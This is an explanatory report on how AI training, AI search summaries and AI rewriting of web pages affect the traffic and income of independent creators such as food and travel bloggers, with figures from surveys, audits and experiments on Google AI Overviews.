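# How AI reuse of web content affects independent creators' income, and what creators can do about it

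## How independent websites earn money and what they gave search engines in return

Independent creators are people or very small teams who earn income from their own websites, such as food bloggers, product reviewers, travel writers, and publishers of sites about one town or one hobby. They usually let anyone read for free and make their money from the visits. Search engines, especially Google, have long sent them many of those visits, and in return the creators let search companies copy their pages. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now copy the same pages for systems that answer questions directly, so a reader may get an answer without ever opening the page it came from.

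These answers come from a language model, a program that produces text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what is likely to come next. A company makes one by adjusting billions of numbers in the program until its predictions fit a very large collection of writing, much of it from the web. The model can then summarise or reword a text and answer questions about it.

What a creator stands to lose depends on how the site makes money and on where its readers come from.

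### How a small site earns

Display advertising takes the least work. The owner adds a few lines of code from an ad network, a company that sells advertising space on many sites. When a reader opens a page, the network automatically auctions the ad space to advertisers and shows the winning ads. It keeps a share of the money and passes the rest to the owner, who never deals with advertisers.

The better-paying ad networks set minimums for revenue or traffic. Mediavine, one of the larger networks, accepts sites that already make $5,000 a year from ads. It also runs Journey, a programme for smaller sites with at least 1,000 visits in 30 days from countries such as the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia. Its rival Raptive lowered its minimum in late 2025 from 100,000 page views a month to 25,000. In *What is going on with Mediavine and Raptive at the moment?*, on the site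 Productive Blogging, Eb Gargano guessed that shrinking traffic had pushed both companies to compete for smaller sites.

Affiliate income comes from links to shops. Each link carries a code that identifies the site, and the shop pays the site a commission if the reader buys something. Sponsors pay a fee for a post about their product. Productive Blogging's *How much do bloggers REALLY earn in 2026?* (2026), a survey of 129 bloggers, put the average fee at $938 for sites with 50,000 to 99,000 page views a month and $1,674 for sites with 100,000 to 299,000, though fees varied widely within each group. Subscribers pay by the month or year for articles, for a newsletter or just to keep the site going. 404 Media, a very small technology news company, has relied since its first day on "asking our readers to support us".

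These kinds of income depend on traffic to different degrees. Ad and affiliate income rises and falls with the number of visitors. Sponsors pay to reach an audience, though Gargano notes that social media followers now often count for more than page views. Subscription income depends less on steady traffic because a subscriber has to discover the site only once.

### Visits, page views and RPM

A visit, or session in traffic-measuring software, is one person's stay on a site. A page view is one page loaded during that stay, so a reader who opens three recipes counts as one visit and three page views. RPM is revenue per thousand units, such as visits or page views, calculated by dividing earnings by the number of units and multiplying by 1,000.

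RPM figures are hard to compare when people don't say whether they counted ads, page views or visits. Google's *Ad RPM* defines the rate as earnings per thousand ads displayed, and gives the example of £180 from 45,000 ads, an RPM of £4. If each page held five such ads, the same site would earn £20 per thousand page views, and even more per thousand visits.

In Productive Blogging's survey, which ran from January to April 2026, bloggers who lived mainly from ads earned an average of $33.16 per thousand page views. Those who lived mainly from affiliate links earned $34.66, down from $40.24 a year earlier, and those who relied on sponsored posts earned $100. Productive Blogging recruited the respondents from its own mailing list, courses and community. These are people who work at earning money from their blogs, so the averages are probably higher than for bloggers in general.

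At the lower end, students of a travel-blogging course reported RPMs on Journey from $4 to $35 (Farishta, 2025, *Bloggers*), though the figures don't separate page views from visits. Most of those on another network, SHE Media, reported single digits to low teens. In *RPM Significantly Lower Than Expected*, a request for help on Journey's support forum, the owner of a fitness and lifestyle site reported 9,696 page views in 8,789 visits for January 2026 at an RPM of $6.14, which comes to less than $60 for the month.

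So $4 to $35 per thousand is a fair range for a small site with ads. To make $4,000 a month, a creator needs about 121,000 page views at the survey's average rate, but about 650,000 at the fitness site's rate. Part of the spread comes from where readers live, since advertisers pay more for American readers. Farishta found that sites about Australian destinations were often among the lowest earners.

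### How a page reaches a reader

A new page earns nothing from ads until people find and visit it. In its guide for site owners, Google describes the stages through which its search engine connects readers with pages.

A search engine starts by crawling the web with a program that fetches pages automatically. Google's main crawler is called Googlebot. No central register of web pages exists, so Googlebot finds new ones by following links from pages it already has, or from a list that the site's owner submits. It downloads the text, images and video, and runs the page's code as a browser would, because many pages show their content only after that code runs. Googlebot may refetch a news site's front page every few minutes, but wait a month before returning to a page that has not changed in years.

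Next, Google's software indexes the pages it has downloaded. It analyses them, groups those with similar content, selects the most representative page from each group, and may store the result in the index, a database of hundreds of billions of pages. When someone types a query, the software searches this index rather than the live web. It then ranks the matching pages by hundreds of factors, including the searcher's location, language and device, and displays a list of links with a short extract under each.

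The last step is the referral, a visit that arrives through a link on another site or service. The creator earns money only at this step. The earlier steps use a little of the owner's server capacity and give Google a copy of the work.

Website owners accepted this copying because it brought them visitors, since a search engine cannot list a page it has not read. Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day* (2025) describes the bargain as "let us copy your content for search, and we'll send you traffic." Cloudflare sells tools for blocking crawlers, so it has an interest in describing the bargain as broken, but its account of the original terms is hard to dispute. Google also gave owners ways to earn money from the traffic, through its advertising network AdSense, and to measure it, through Google Analytics.

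### An exchange without a contract

Creators and search engines never signed a contract for this exchange. Google says in its guide that it does not guarantee to crawl, index or show a page, even one that follows all its rules, and that it takes no payment for a higher rank. Creators can withdraw, most simply by using a text file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away, but they cannot demand a number of visitors in return for letting a search engine copy their pages.

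A court may recognise that websites and search engines supply each other without finding that either owes the other anything. The publisher Penske Media and the education company Chegg each sued Google, arguing that it had coerced them into an anticompetitive trade. Google answered that neither company had alleged even the agreement with Google that such a claim requires (Whitford, 2025, *Penske Media fails to show reciprocal dealing in US AI search case*). In a separate case brought by small newspapers, the US judge Amit Mehta came closer to the publishers' view that there was a trade. Press Gazette reports that he described the exchange as "a sale of one product conditioned on the reciprocal supply of another". He was explaining why it was not tying, the antitrust offence of making customers buy one product to get another, and he dismissed the case in March 2026.

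The number of visitors that websites received in return for being crawled could also change. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, told a television interviewer in May 2025 that Google had once sent one visitor for every two pages it crawled. By then, Net Influencer reports, the rate was one for every fifteen.

### Why a one-person site depends on search

A newspaper's subscribers open its app, type its address or click through from its morning email. They come whether or not Google ranks the day's articles well, and they have already paid. Digiday's *Why publishers fear traffic, ad declines from Google’s AI-generated search results* reports estimates that Google supplied 32.5% of the New York Times's organic (unpaid) traffic in April 2024, compared with 72% for Forbes and 60% for USA Today. All three are large organisations, so size alone does not free a publisher from relying on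 search, and readers' habit of coming back does more to reduce that reliance.

Most independent creators benefit less from that habit. Someone who wants to know how long to boil an egg, or which ferry goes to an island, has no loyalty to any particular blog. Google was the main source of traffic for almost all the travel bloggers who answered Farishta, followed by Pinterest and Facebook. When Productive Blogging asked which single strategy had raised income most over the past year, the top answer was search engine optimisation, which means arranging pages so that they rank well in search results.

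Columbia Journalism Review's *Traffic Apocalypse* (2025) describes how larger publishers have been trying to reduce their dependence on search with new subscriptions, newsletters, events, membership programmes and apps. A person working alone can do some of this, and 404 Media shows that a tiny team can build a business on it, but running a membership scheme takes time away from making the pages that attract members. As one would expect, small publishers have so far lost more search traffic than large ones. Axios' *The digital world disruption* (2026) cites figures from the analytics company Chartbeat showing that small publishers lost 60% of their search referrals over two years, while large ones lost 22%. Chartbeat's small publishers are not all one-person sites, and the figures don't show how much of the gap comes from dependence on search.

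### Answers on the results page before generative AI

Google began answering questions itself well before it had a language model to write the answers. Some answers came from its Knowledge Graph, a database of facts that the company curates. Others were featured snippets, passages that its software copied from a web page and displayed in a box above the links.

The Outline's *How Google eats a business whole* describes what this did to one small site. Brian Warner started CelebrityNetWorth in 2008 to estimate how rich famous people were, left his job for it in 2012, and employed twelve people at the site's peak. In 2014, Google asked him for the data, for free, to use in its Knowledge Graph. Warner refused because he thought most people wanted only the number and would not click once they had it. In February 2016, he said, featured snippets appeared for all 25,000 celebrities in his database.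 To check where they came from, he had planted entries for friends who were not famous, and Google displayed those too. Some of the snippets linked to other sites that had taken the number from CelebrityNetWorth. By January 2017, traffic was 65% lower than a year before, and Warner had laid off half the staff.

The traffic figures are Warner's own, and a site can lose visitors for several reasons. But his traffic partly recovered when Google later cut back the snippets for lesser-known celebrities, which suggests the snippets were one cause. Google replied that snippets name their source and let users click through to it.

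For search as a whole, the usual measure is the share of zero-click searches, in which the user clicks no result. The longest series comes from SparkToro, an audience-research company. Its founder, Rand Fishkin, buys or borrows data from firms that record what large panels of people do in their browsers. SparkToro's figures for the United States are as follows.

| Period | Searches without a click | Source of the panel |
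|---|---|---|
| 2016 | about 45% | Jumpshot |
| First quarter of 2019 | 49% | Jumpshot |
| 2024 | 60.45% (first published as 58.5%) | Datos |
| January to April 2026 | 68.01% | Similarweb |

The share of Google searches that end without a click has risen, but the size of each increase is uncertain. SparkToro's *Less than One Third of Google Searches Still Send a Click* (2026) acknowledges that its data are only partly comparable, since the panels contain different people and devices. SparkToro's *2024 Zero-Click Search Study* (2024) put the share at 58.5%, while the 2026 study gives 60.45% for the same year but reports a 9.51-point fall in clicks, which fits only the older figure. The rise over those two years was therefore either 7.6 or 9.5 points. None of the panels covers Google's own mobile app, where Fishkin expects even fewer clicks.

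Phones account for much of the early rise in searches that end without a click. In the Jumpshot data, desktop behaviour hardly changed between 2016 and 2019, but unpaid clicks on phones fell by almost a fifth, and SparkToro found that nearly two-thirds of phone searches ended without a click. Generative AI had no part in that early rise, but the rise since 2024 coincides with the spread of AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google now places above many results.

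Google has called the zero-click measure misleading. Its best argument is that the measure counts searches in which someone simply rewords a bad query, which take no visitor away from any website. SparkToro's definition does include these searches, along with those cut short by an interruption, and in its 2024 data about 22% of all searches ended in a new query. The zero-click share therefore overstates how often Google's page satisfies people, but reworded queries would explain the trend only if they had become much more common. They have become somewhat more common, with the share of searches that led to another search rising by 7.2 percentage points between 2024 and 2026.

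Google also says that it has sent more traffic to the open web every year since its founding. This can be true even while clicks per search fall, if the number of searches grows fast enough, and SparkToro judged in 2024 that total traffic was roughly stable for that reason. According to Search Engine Roundtable, every 1,000 American searches led to 360 clicks on sites outside Google's own properties and ads in 2024, and 276 in early 2026. Searches would have had to increase by about 30% over that period to keep the number of clicks level.

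A site can lose most of its traffic even while Google sends more visitors to the web overall. CelebrityNetWorth lost two-thirds of its traffic in a year when, according to Google, the web was receiving more visitors from Google than ever before.

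## Three ways AI systems reuse a web page

Suppose a blogger publishes a recipe for Christmas cake. AI systems can reuse that page in three ways. A company can train a model on it, which changes the model's parameters, the numbers inside it. A search service can fetch the page when someone asks about Christmas cake and write an answer from it, which is called grounding. Or a stranger can use a model to reword the recipe and then publish the result elsewhere, which is called rewriting.

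### Training

The recipe can reach an AI company through the company's own crawler or through someone else's archive. The best-known archive is Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies web pages and gives the copies away. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) describes a two-week crawl that collected 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains. About a third of the addresses were new to the archive.

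AI companies have used this material heavily. *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that The New York Times, in its lawsuit against OpenAI, put Common Crawl at 60% of the training mix for GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT. Google, Anthropic, Nvidia, Meta and Amazon have also trained models on it, according to a report in The Atlantic quoted in Slashdot's *Common Crawl Criticized for 'Quietly Funneling Paywalled Articles to AI Developers'*. So a company's training data may include the cake recipe even if the company's crawler has never visited the blog.

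Raw pages make poor training material, so engineers use software to strip out menus, ads and code, discard spam and pages in unwanted languages, and drop near-duplicates. These filters evaluate only the text, so an untested recipe that reads well has about the same chance of getting through as a tested one.

A program then splits the remaining text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a number. "Cake" is usually one token, while "marzipan" may be split into two or three. The training software feeds the model a sequence of tokens, and the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next.

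Suppose the recipe reads "feed the cake with brandy", and after "feed the cake with" the model gives "brandy" a probability of 0.02. The software scores the error as the negative logarithm of that probability, −ln 0.02, which is about 3.9. A probability of 1 would score zero. The software then calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the score, and adjusts them all slightly to lower it. In practice, it averages the errors over a large batch of text before each adjustment, so the adjustment reflects many unrelated pages as well as the recipe.

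The finished model consists of parameters that make some continuations of a text likelier than others. It contains no file with the recipe in it and no reliable record of where the text came from. A model can usually reproduce the advice to bake a rich fruit cake slowly at a low temperature, because thousands of recipes include it. A detail that one blogger worked out alone, such as the right baking time for an unusual tin, affects the parameters much less. *The Truth Behind AI-Generated Food Content*, from the food blog From a Chef's Kitchen, describes asking ChatGPT where its recipes came from. ChatGPT replied that it generated them from patterns in its training text and did not retrieve them. A model's description of itself is weak evidence, but this one is consistent with how a model answers without a web search.

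Models sometimes reproduce passages word for word. This happens most with text that occurs many times in the training data, because each repetition adjusts the model's parameters in the same direction. It is also more common in larger models and when the user's prompt contains the start of the passage. A model is unlikely to reproduce a single blog recipe unless many other sites have copied it and the filter for duplicates missed the copies.

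The blogger can delete the page but cannot remove its effect on a finished model. Training spreads the influence of each text across many parameters that other texts also shape, so engineers cannot find and erase just the cake recipe. They can train a new model without the page, which is very expensive, or block the old one from printing particular passages. Researchers are developing "machine unlearning", which adjusts a finished model so that it behaves as though a text had never been in its training data, but it is hard to show that all of the text's influence is gone.

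Withdrawing a page from Common Crawl is difficult for a different reason. Its executive director, Skrenta (2025), wrote in *Setting the Record Straight* that the archive files cannot be edited after publication without breaking their integrity. Common Crawl instead leaves the page out of later crawls and hides it from its public search tools. As Skrenta acknowledges, a "no captures" result in those tools does not show what the archive still holds. According to Tobitt, The Atlantic reported in November 2025 that articles from The New York Times and Danish publishers were still available after Common Crawl had agreed to remove them. Skrenta denied misleading anyone and said nobody had claimed that removal was instantaneous or complete. A removal request also cannot recall copies that AI companies have already downloaded.

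### Grounding

An AI answer engine is a service that answers questions in its own words from web sources. Suppose someone asks one how long to bake a six-inch Christmas cake. The service turns the question into one or more searches, perhaps one for baking times by tin size and another for oven temperatures. Google calls this query fan-out. The service then looks for matching pages in a search index, fetches pages live, or does both.

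Software selects the passages from those pages that best fit the question, such as a paragraph or a list of ingredients. It puts them into the model's prompt with the question. The model then writes an answer, and the service adds links to the pages. Researchers call this process retrieval-augmented generation.

None of this changes the model's parameters. If the blogger corrects the baking time or takes the page down, answers can change as soon as the service refreshes its copy. But the model still has what it learned in training, so it can add details that aren't in any of the pages it was given.

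Google uses grounding in two parts of its search engine, AI Overviews and AI Mode. AI Overviews are written by a custom version of Google's Gemini model that works with its ranking systems and its Knowledge Graph, according to Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery's *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026). Google shows an overview only when its systems determine that it would add something to the usual results. AI Mode is a separate view that replaces the list of links with an AI-written answer and lets the user ask follow-up questions. *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), a decision by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, treats both as features of Google Search that can use the pages Google's search crawler collects. The blogger let Googlebot crawl the recipe so that it could appear in search results, and Google can now use the same copy to produce an AI answer above those results.

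AI recipe summaries are weakest when they blend several pages. *AI slop recipes are taking over the Internet* (The Star, 2025) gives an example of these summaries getting the basics wrong. It describes an AI-assembled version of a Christmas cake by Eb Gargano of Productive Blogging, who also has a recipe site, Easy Peasy Foodie. The instructions were to bake a six-inch cake for three to four hours at 160°C. Search Engine Land, summarising a Bloomberg investigation, reports that Overviews blend steps from several bloggers and often place the result above the links to their sites.

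Adam Gallagher, who runs the food blog Inspired Taste with his wife Joanne, calls the results "Frankenstein recipes". Search Engine Roundtable reports that some name the blog as the source but change the recipe. Such credit may be worse than none, since a reader whose cake fails will blame the blogger. According to Goodman's *Baker beware*, Google told CNN that Overviews are a starting point and that "people still want to go and read original recipes from creators."

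### What an audit of AI Overviews found

Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending Google searches from Virginia between 13 March and 21 April 2026, each in a fresh browser so that earlier searches could not influence the results. They recorded each Overview and the pages it cited.

An Overview appeared for 13.7% of the searches. That average is a poor guide for a recipe blogger because half the searches were about sport, where the rate was 9.8%. The sample of trending searches also leaves out most of the steady queries that small sites depend on. Searches phrased as questions brought up an Overview 64.7% of the time, and those starting with "how" did so 84.3% of the time, against 9.5% for searches that were not questions. The rate was 24.6% for food and drink and 8.7% for travel, though each figure rests on fewer than 300 searches. A search like "how long do I bake a Christmas cake" is probably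 far more likely than average to bring up an Overview.

A typical Overview cited eight pages. On average, about 30% of the websites it cited did not appear on the first page of ordinary results for the same search, so a site's ranking does not determine whether it is cited. The hundred most-cited sites, led by YouTube and Wikipedia, received 57% of all citations. Thousands of smaller sites shared the rest, and more than half of all cited sites appeared only once in 40 days.

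Xu and colleagues report that the Overview's sources were more credible than the ordinary results on the first page, about half of which came from social media and other sites of user posts. The top three ordinary results, however, scored slightly higher than the Overview's sources. The scores come from ratings of news sites and cover about 60% of the citations, so they are weak evidence of whether Google picks good food blogs.

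To check accuracy, the researchers had a language model split the Overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each with the text of the cited pages. It found no support for 11.0% of them. About 7% of all claims appeared in none of the cited pages, 2.7% contradicted a cited page, and for 1.4% the cited pages contradicted one another. Human annotators reviewed 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98.

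The true rate may be lower, because the software did not read cited pages on social media and video sites. Even if those pages supported every doubtful claim they could have, about 5.3% of claims would still have no support. Some of the mismatches also involved weather forecasts and school closures that had changed before the researchers fetched the page.

An Overview could get a perfect score on this test and still give a Frankenstein recipe, because the researchers counted a claim as supported if any of the cited pages backed it up. It could take the quantities from one blogger and the oven temperature from another, and both claims would pass even if nobody had ever baked the cake that way.

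### Rewriting

To rewrite a page, someone copies the text of the cake recipe, asks a model to reword it, and publishes the output on another website. They can also use an image generator to change the angle, colours or background of the photographs. Rewriting doesn't require the kind of crawler that AI companies run, and software can automate the whole process for hundreds of pages.

Such a site costs little to set up. A reporter at 404 Media paid $365.63 in total for one, including the fee for a freelancer who built it around ChatGPT. The site published 53 articles in one day, and the reporter wrote none of them.

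An older method swapped individual words and was easier to spot. The travel writer behind Blogger at Large found a copy of a new post about Santa Barbara on another site within minutes of publishing the original. The copying software had changed "highway" to "freeway", "things to do" to "issues to do", and the blog's name to "Blogger at Giant". A language model rewords whole sentences and rarely makes such mistakes, so its copies are harder to recognise and to find with a text search.

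Some creators have found AI-rewritten copies of their work. The founders of the travel site FamilyVacationist discovered that a website based in Bulgaria had used AI to remix their articles, according to the site's *Why Real Human Experiences Matter*. The copies were already appearing beside the originals in search results. 404 Media reports that the new owners of TUAW, a defunct technology blog, ran its old articles through a summarising tool and republished them under the names of writers who had not written them.

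Most cases that food bloggers describe involve photographs. The blog From a Chef's Kitchen shows AI-altered versions of its pictures of an Italian pot roast and a cherry tomato tart next to the originals. Someone had posted the altered pictures on Pinterest, a site where people save and share images that link to web pages. A seller on the marketplace Etsy was also charging for the pot roast recipe, which is free on the blog. Marquez's *How to Spot Fake Recipes Online* describes how several viral Facebook posts used cropped, rotated and recoloured versions of a photo of refried beans, with no credit or link. It also reports that an altered photo from another blog, Coley Cooks, led Pinterest users to a site of AI-generated recipes.

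These are the creators' own accounts, and neither FamilyVacationist nor the food bloggers measured how many visits they lost. The side-by-side photographs are still good evidence of copying. Copying is harder to prove when someone rewords a recipe, because two cooks can independently arrive at similar ingredient lists. The documented cases therefore probably understate how much text people copy this way.

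The number of AI recipe sites is a poor measure of rewriting, however. Dupré (2026) reports in *Recipe Scammers Are Using an AI-Generated Emily Blunt as a Slop Puppet* that Zach Edwards of Decrypt Ads, a company that tracks online advertising, identified about 2,100 domains that appear to publish AI-generated recipes under the names of invented cooks. Edwards began with about 400 suspicious sites and found the others through shared technical traits, but did not trace the recipes to particular blogs. Many may come from a model that was not given a page to reword. In that case, the original bloggers contributed only through training, and none of them can point to a copy. Defector found both methods in tutorials for running such sites, with some recipes coming from ChatGPT and others taken from popular posts on Facebook and Pinterest.

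Both kinds of site compete with the cake blogger for the same readers and advertising money. According to Goodman, Raptive told CNN that creators earn about $30 to $50 per thousand page views, and that a site of AI recipes can earn as much from pages made in minutes. Raptive blocked nearly 600 sites for AI-related problems in 2025. Other advertising companies are less strict, and Decrypt Ads found that the AI recipe sites often rely on Russian and Chinese ad companies.

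Brown Brothers Media, one of the larger operations, buys established news sites and fills them with AI-written and plagiarised articles under invented bylines. Its owners say it gets 50 million page views a month, according to *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Dupré and Christian, 2026).

### How the three routes differ for the creator

| | Training | Grounding | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
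| When the copy is made | Before the model is finished, often months before anyone uses it | When someone asks, or earlier for a search index | Whenever a third party chooses, sometimes minutes after publication |
| Is the source named? | Almost never | Usually, with a link | Rarely |
| Can a visit follow? | Not from the model's answer alone | Yes, if the reader clicks | Hardly ever |
| Who profits? | The AI company | The search or AI company, and the creator if the reader clicks | The site's operator, its ad network and the platforms that spread it |

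Grounding is the only route that normally offers the creator the chance of a visit in return. Just over half of the pages cited in the Overviews that Xu and colleagues collected carried display ads, and in food and drink the share was 58%. Sites with display ads earn no ad revenue from a reader who stops at the summary.

A company that loses one way of using a page can also make up for it with another. When the CMA proposed letting websites keep their pages out of Google's grounding, many publishers objected that the plan did not cover fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a particular task. Google could then have fine-tuned its search model on the pages it could no longer use for grounding. The CMA's final decision covers both grounding and fine-tuning.

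Some products don't fit neatly into one column. An AI browser is a web browser with a built-in model that can read pages for the user. If a user opens the cake recipe and asks the model for the baking time, this is grounding, because the model works from a page fetched on request and its parameters don't change. But the page loads as it would in any browser, so the blogger's traffic software may count a visit and the ads may earn money, even if the user reads only the model's answer. If the browser opens the page in the background, the software may count a visit even though nobody sees the ads. And if the company keeps the text to train its next model, it uses the same page load for both grounding and training.

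Grounding can become rewriting when a user publishes the result. NotebookLM is a Google tool that answers questions and makes summaries from documents or web pages the user supplies. In November 2025, Google's own NotebookLM team posted an AI-generated infographic of a Thanksgiving stuffing recipe. According to PiunikaWeb (2025), Jessica Merchant, who runs the food blog How Sweet Eats, noticed that it was essentially her recipe, copied word for word. If the team made the infographic in the usual way, by giving the tool Merchant's page, the tool was only doing grounding for a single user. The infographic became a rewritten copy when the team published it. Google deleted the post after someone publicly pointed out the resemblance.

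## Whether an AI answer replaces the visit

Suppose an AI Overview tells someone how long to bake a Christmas cake and lists a food blog among its sources. If that person would otherwise have opened the blog, the answer has replaced a visit, which economists call substitution. If the person had never heard of the blog and followed the link, the answer has added a visit, which is called complementarity. One Overview can have both effects on different readers, and the creator gains or loses depending on which is more common.

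Some earlier services that reused publishers' work brought them readers. Google News, for example, shows headlines and short extracts with links. When it closed in Spain in December 2014, news reading fell by roughly 20%, according to research cited in *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026). But an AI Overview often tells readers everything they want to know, which a two-line extract seldom does.

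### Why falling clicks don't settle the question

Comparing a creator's search visits before and after Google launched AI Overviews in May 2024 doesn't show how much of any drop Overviews caused. Over the same months, people also took up chatbots and Google changed how it ranks pages, so the comparison combines the effects of all three.

It can be misleading to blame AI Overviews for the whole fall in clicks on searches where they appear. The marketing firm Seer Interactive tracked the click-through rate, the share of times people click a link when it appears, for 42 client organisations. On searches with an Overview, the rate for unpaid links fell 61% between June 2024 and September 2025, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. On searches without one, it also fell 41% in a year, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*. An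 Overview can't take clicks on a page where it doesn't appear, so something else was probably reducing clicks on both kinds of search.

Comparing searches with and without an Overview on the same day avoids that problem, but the two groups contain different kinds of searches. Google shows Overviews more often for questions, and many questions have short answers that people could already read in the extracts under the links. These searches might have produced few clicks even without an Overview.

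To isolate the Overview's effect, researchers need to compare the same kinds of searches, by the same kinds of people, in the same weeks, with and without the Overview.

### Hiding Overviews at random

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, did this with a browser extension, a small program that can change what Chrome displays. They recruited Americans through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid research, and observed each for two weeks in January and February 2026. Their registered plan, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026), called for about 1,500 participants. They ended up with 1,065 of the 3,710 people who started the screening survey, after excluding those who rarely used Google or seemed to use their computer mainly for surveys. They also removed 19 people whose job was rating search results for Google.

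The software randomly assigned participants to three groups. The 396 people in the control group saw Google as usual. For another 374, the extension removed every Overview before it appeared and moved the other results up to fill the gap. The remaining 295 got AI Mode, Google's conversational search, whenever they searched. The groups were similar in age, browsing history and trust in AI. In the first two groups, over 95% said afterwards that they had noticed no change or weren't sure, so few of them can have changed their behaviour because they guessed the study's purpose.

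The extension also recorded when it hid an Overview, so the researchers could compare searches that showed an Overview in one group with searches that would have shown one in the other.

*The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that Overviews reduced organic clicks by 39.8% and increased zero-click searches by 34.5%. These figures come from the June revision and differ slightly from those first published in April 2026. PPC Land gives the rates behind these percentages. People made 0.37 organic clicks per search when they saw the Overview and 0.62 when the extension hid it, and 73% of searches ended without a click with the Overview, compared with 54% without it.

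The click count includes clicks on links inside the Overview, so 39.8% is a net loss. Agarwal and Sen report that these links drew only about 8% of all clicks.

The extension changed nothing on searches that did not trigger an Overview, so the two groups should have behaved alike on them. In the April draft, the control group made 0.63 clicks per search and the other group made 0.66, a difference small enough to be chance.

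The effect came almost entirely from Overviews at the top of the page, where more than 80% of them appeared. With an Overview there, people clicked the first ordinary result 0.12 times per search, compared with 0.23 without it. Overviews further down made no measurable difference, but Google's systems decide the position, so those may also have been different kinds of searches. Still, creators whose pages rank first seem to have the most to lose.

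Overviews could still help websites if they made people search more. Over two weeks, people in the control group made about 98 searches each, and those without Overviews made about five fewer. That difference could easily be chance, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out that Overviews modestly increased searching. Total clicks are a better test because they depend on both the number of searches and the clicks per search. On the affected searches, people in the control group averaged 16 clicks over the two weeks, and people without Overviews averaged 7.6 more. Any extra searching caused by Overviews did not make up for the lost clicks.

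The average reduction in clicks across all searches was smaller than 39.8%, because only about 41% of searches triggered an Overview. In the April draft, people made 0.52 clicks per search with Overviews available and 0.64 without them, a reduction of about 19%.

People in the AI Mode group made only 0.36 clicks per search, even counting a whole conversation as one search. The researchers treat this result as exploratory because many people in the group left early or installed other software to get the ordinary results back. Those who stayed rated their satisfaction with Google more than a point lower on a five-point scale than the control group did. Hiding Overviews made no measurable difference to satisfaction, the perceived quality of information or how easily people said they found it.

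This study is the best evidence so far on whether Overviews replace visits, but it covers only desktop Chrome searches in the United States, and paid participants may search differently from other people. It leaves out phones, where an Overview can fill most of the first screen. Two weeks is also too short to show whether people would change their habits if Overviews disappeared for good.

### Google's claims of stable traffic and better visits

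Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, wrote in August 2025 that the volume of clicks to websites was "relatively stable", according to UCLA Anderson Review. Digiday quoted her as saying that outside studies "inaccurately suggest dramatic declines in aggregate traffic." She had also described clicks from pages with Overviews as "higher-quality clicks" from people who stayed longer and were more likely to buy something.

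The experiment tested part of the claim about quality. The researchers recorded whether people used the back button to return to Google, whether they left a site within ten seconds without doing anything else, and how long they stayed on the page. If Overviews mainly prevented hasty visits, the remaining visits should have been longer, with fewer quick exits. None of the three measures differed between the groups, so the lost visits seem to have been about as good as the ones that remained. The researchers did not measure purchases, though, which matter to creators who earn commissions from shops. They also acknowledge that time on a page is hard to measure accurately.

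The claim about total clicks is harder to test. As with Google's older claim about traffic to the open web, the total could stay steady because people search more, even if Overviews replace many visits. Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) reports that page views from Google Search fell 34% between December 2024 and December 2025 at the publishers that use Chartbeat's traffic tools. But those publishers are only part of the web, and forums or shops may have gained the clicks they lost.

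### Browsing records and keyword data

Before the experiment, the most widely quoted evidence came from the Pew Research Center. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025, including 68,879 different Google searches. About 18% of the searches produced an Overview. People clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to pages with an Overview, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the Overview on 1% of visits to pages that had one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of pages with an Overview, compared with 16% of pages without one.

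Chapekis and colleagues write that observational data cannot show that Overviews caused the difference. They are more careful than Fortune (2025), which reported the findings under the words "It's official: Google's AI Overviews are eating search." The difference persisted after they accounted for the length and form of each search and each person's habits, but they could not account for everything that makes one search less likely than another to end in a click.

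Another weakness is that the researchers collected the results pages again on 10 and 11 April, weeks after most of the searches, so some people may have seen an Overview that was gone by then, or searched before one appeared. If such errors were random, they would make the true difference look smaller. Google called the method flawed and the set of searches skewed. But 8% is nearly half below 15%, and that difference is not far from what Agarwal and Sen later found by random assignment, so the main result has held up well.

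Ahrefs, a company that sells tools for search engine optimisation, has published higher figures. In April 2025 it estimated from 300,000 keywords that an Overview reduced clicks to the top-ranking page by 34.5%. In February 2026 it raised the estimate to 58%, according to PPC Land. (The first figure happens to match the experiment's increase in zero-click searches, but the two measure different things.)

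Ahrefs's 58% covers only the top-ranking page, while the experiment's 39.8% covers clicks on every result. In the experiment, an Overview at the top of the page cut clicks on the first result by about 48%, from 0.23 to 0.12 per search, which is only about 10 percentage points below Ahrefs's figure. Ahrefs did not assign Overviews at random, so other changes in search may account for some of its 58%.

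Other keyword data show a falling zero-click rate, which could reflect people learning to click past the summary or a change in the kinds of searches that have Overviews. AdExchanger cites figures from Semrush, another company that sells search tools, in which the rate for keywords with Overviews fell from more than 45% in January 2025 to 38% in October. Over the same months, Semrush found that the share of searches with Overviews that were seeking information fell from 91.3% to 57.1%, according to UCLA Anderson Review, while the share looking for a particular website rose from 0.84% to 10.33%. People who search for a website usually intend to open it, so the average could have improved even if a question about baking times produced no more clicks than before.

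### Why Wikipedia lost only about 5%

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, measured the effect using data from Wikipedia, which publishes monthly counts of visits from search engines to each article. Google made Overviews standard in the United States in May 2024 but did not begin doing so in the European Union until early 2025, so they could compare English articles, many of whose readers are American, with the German and French versions of the same articles.

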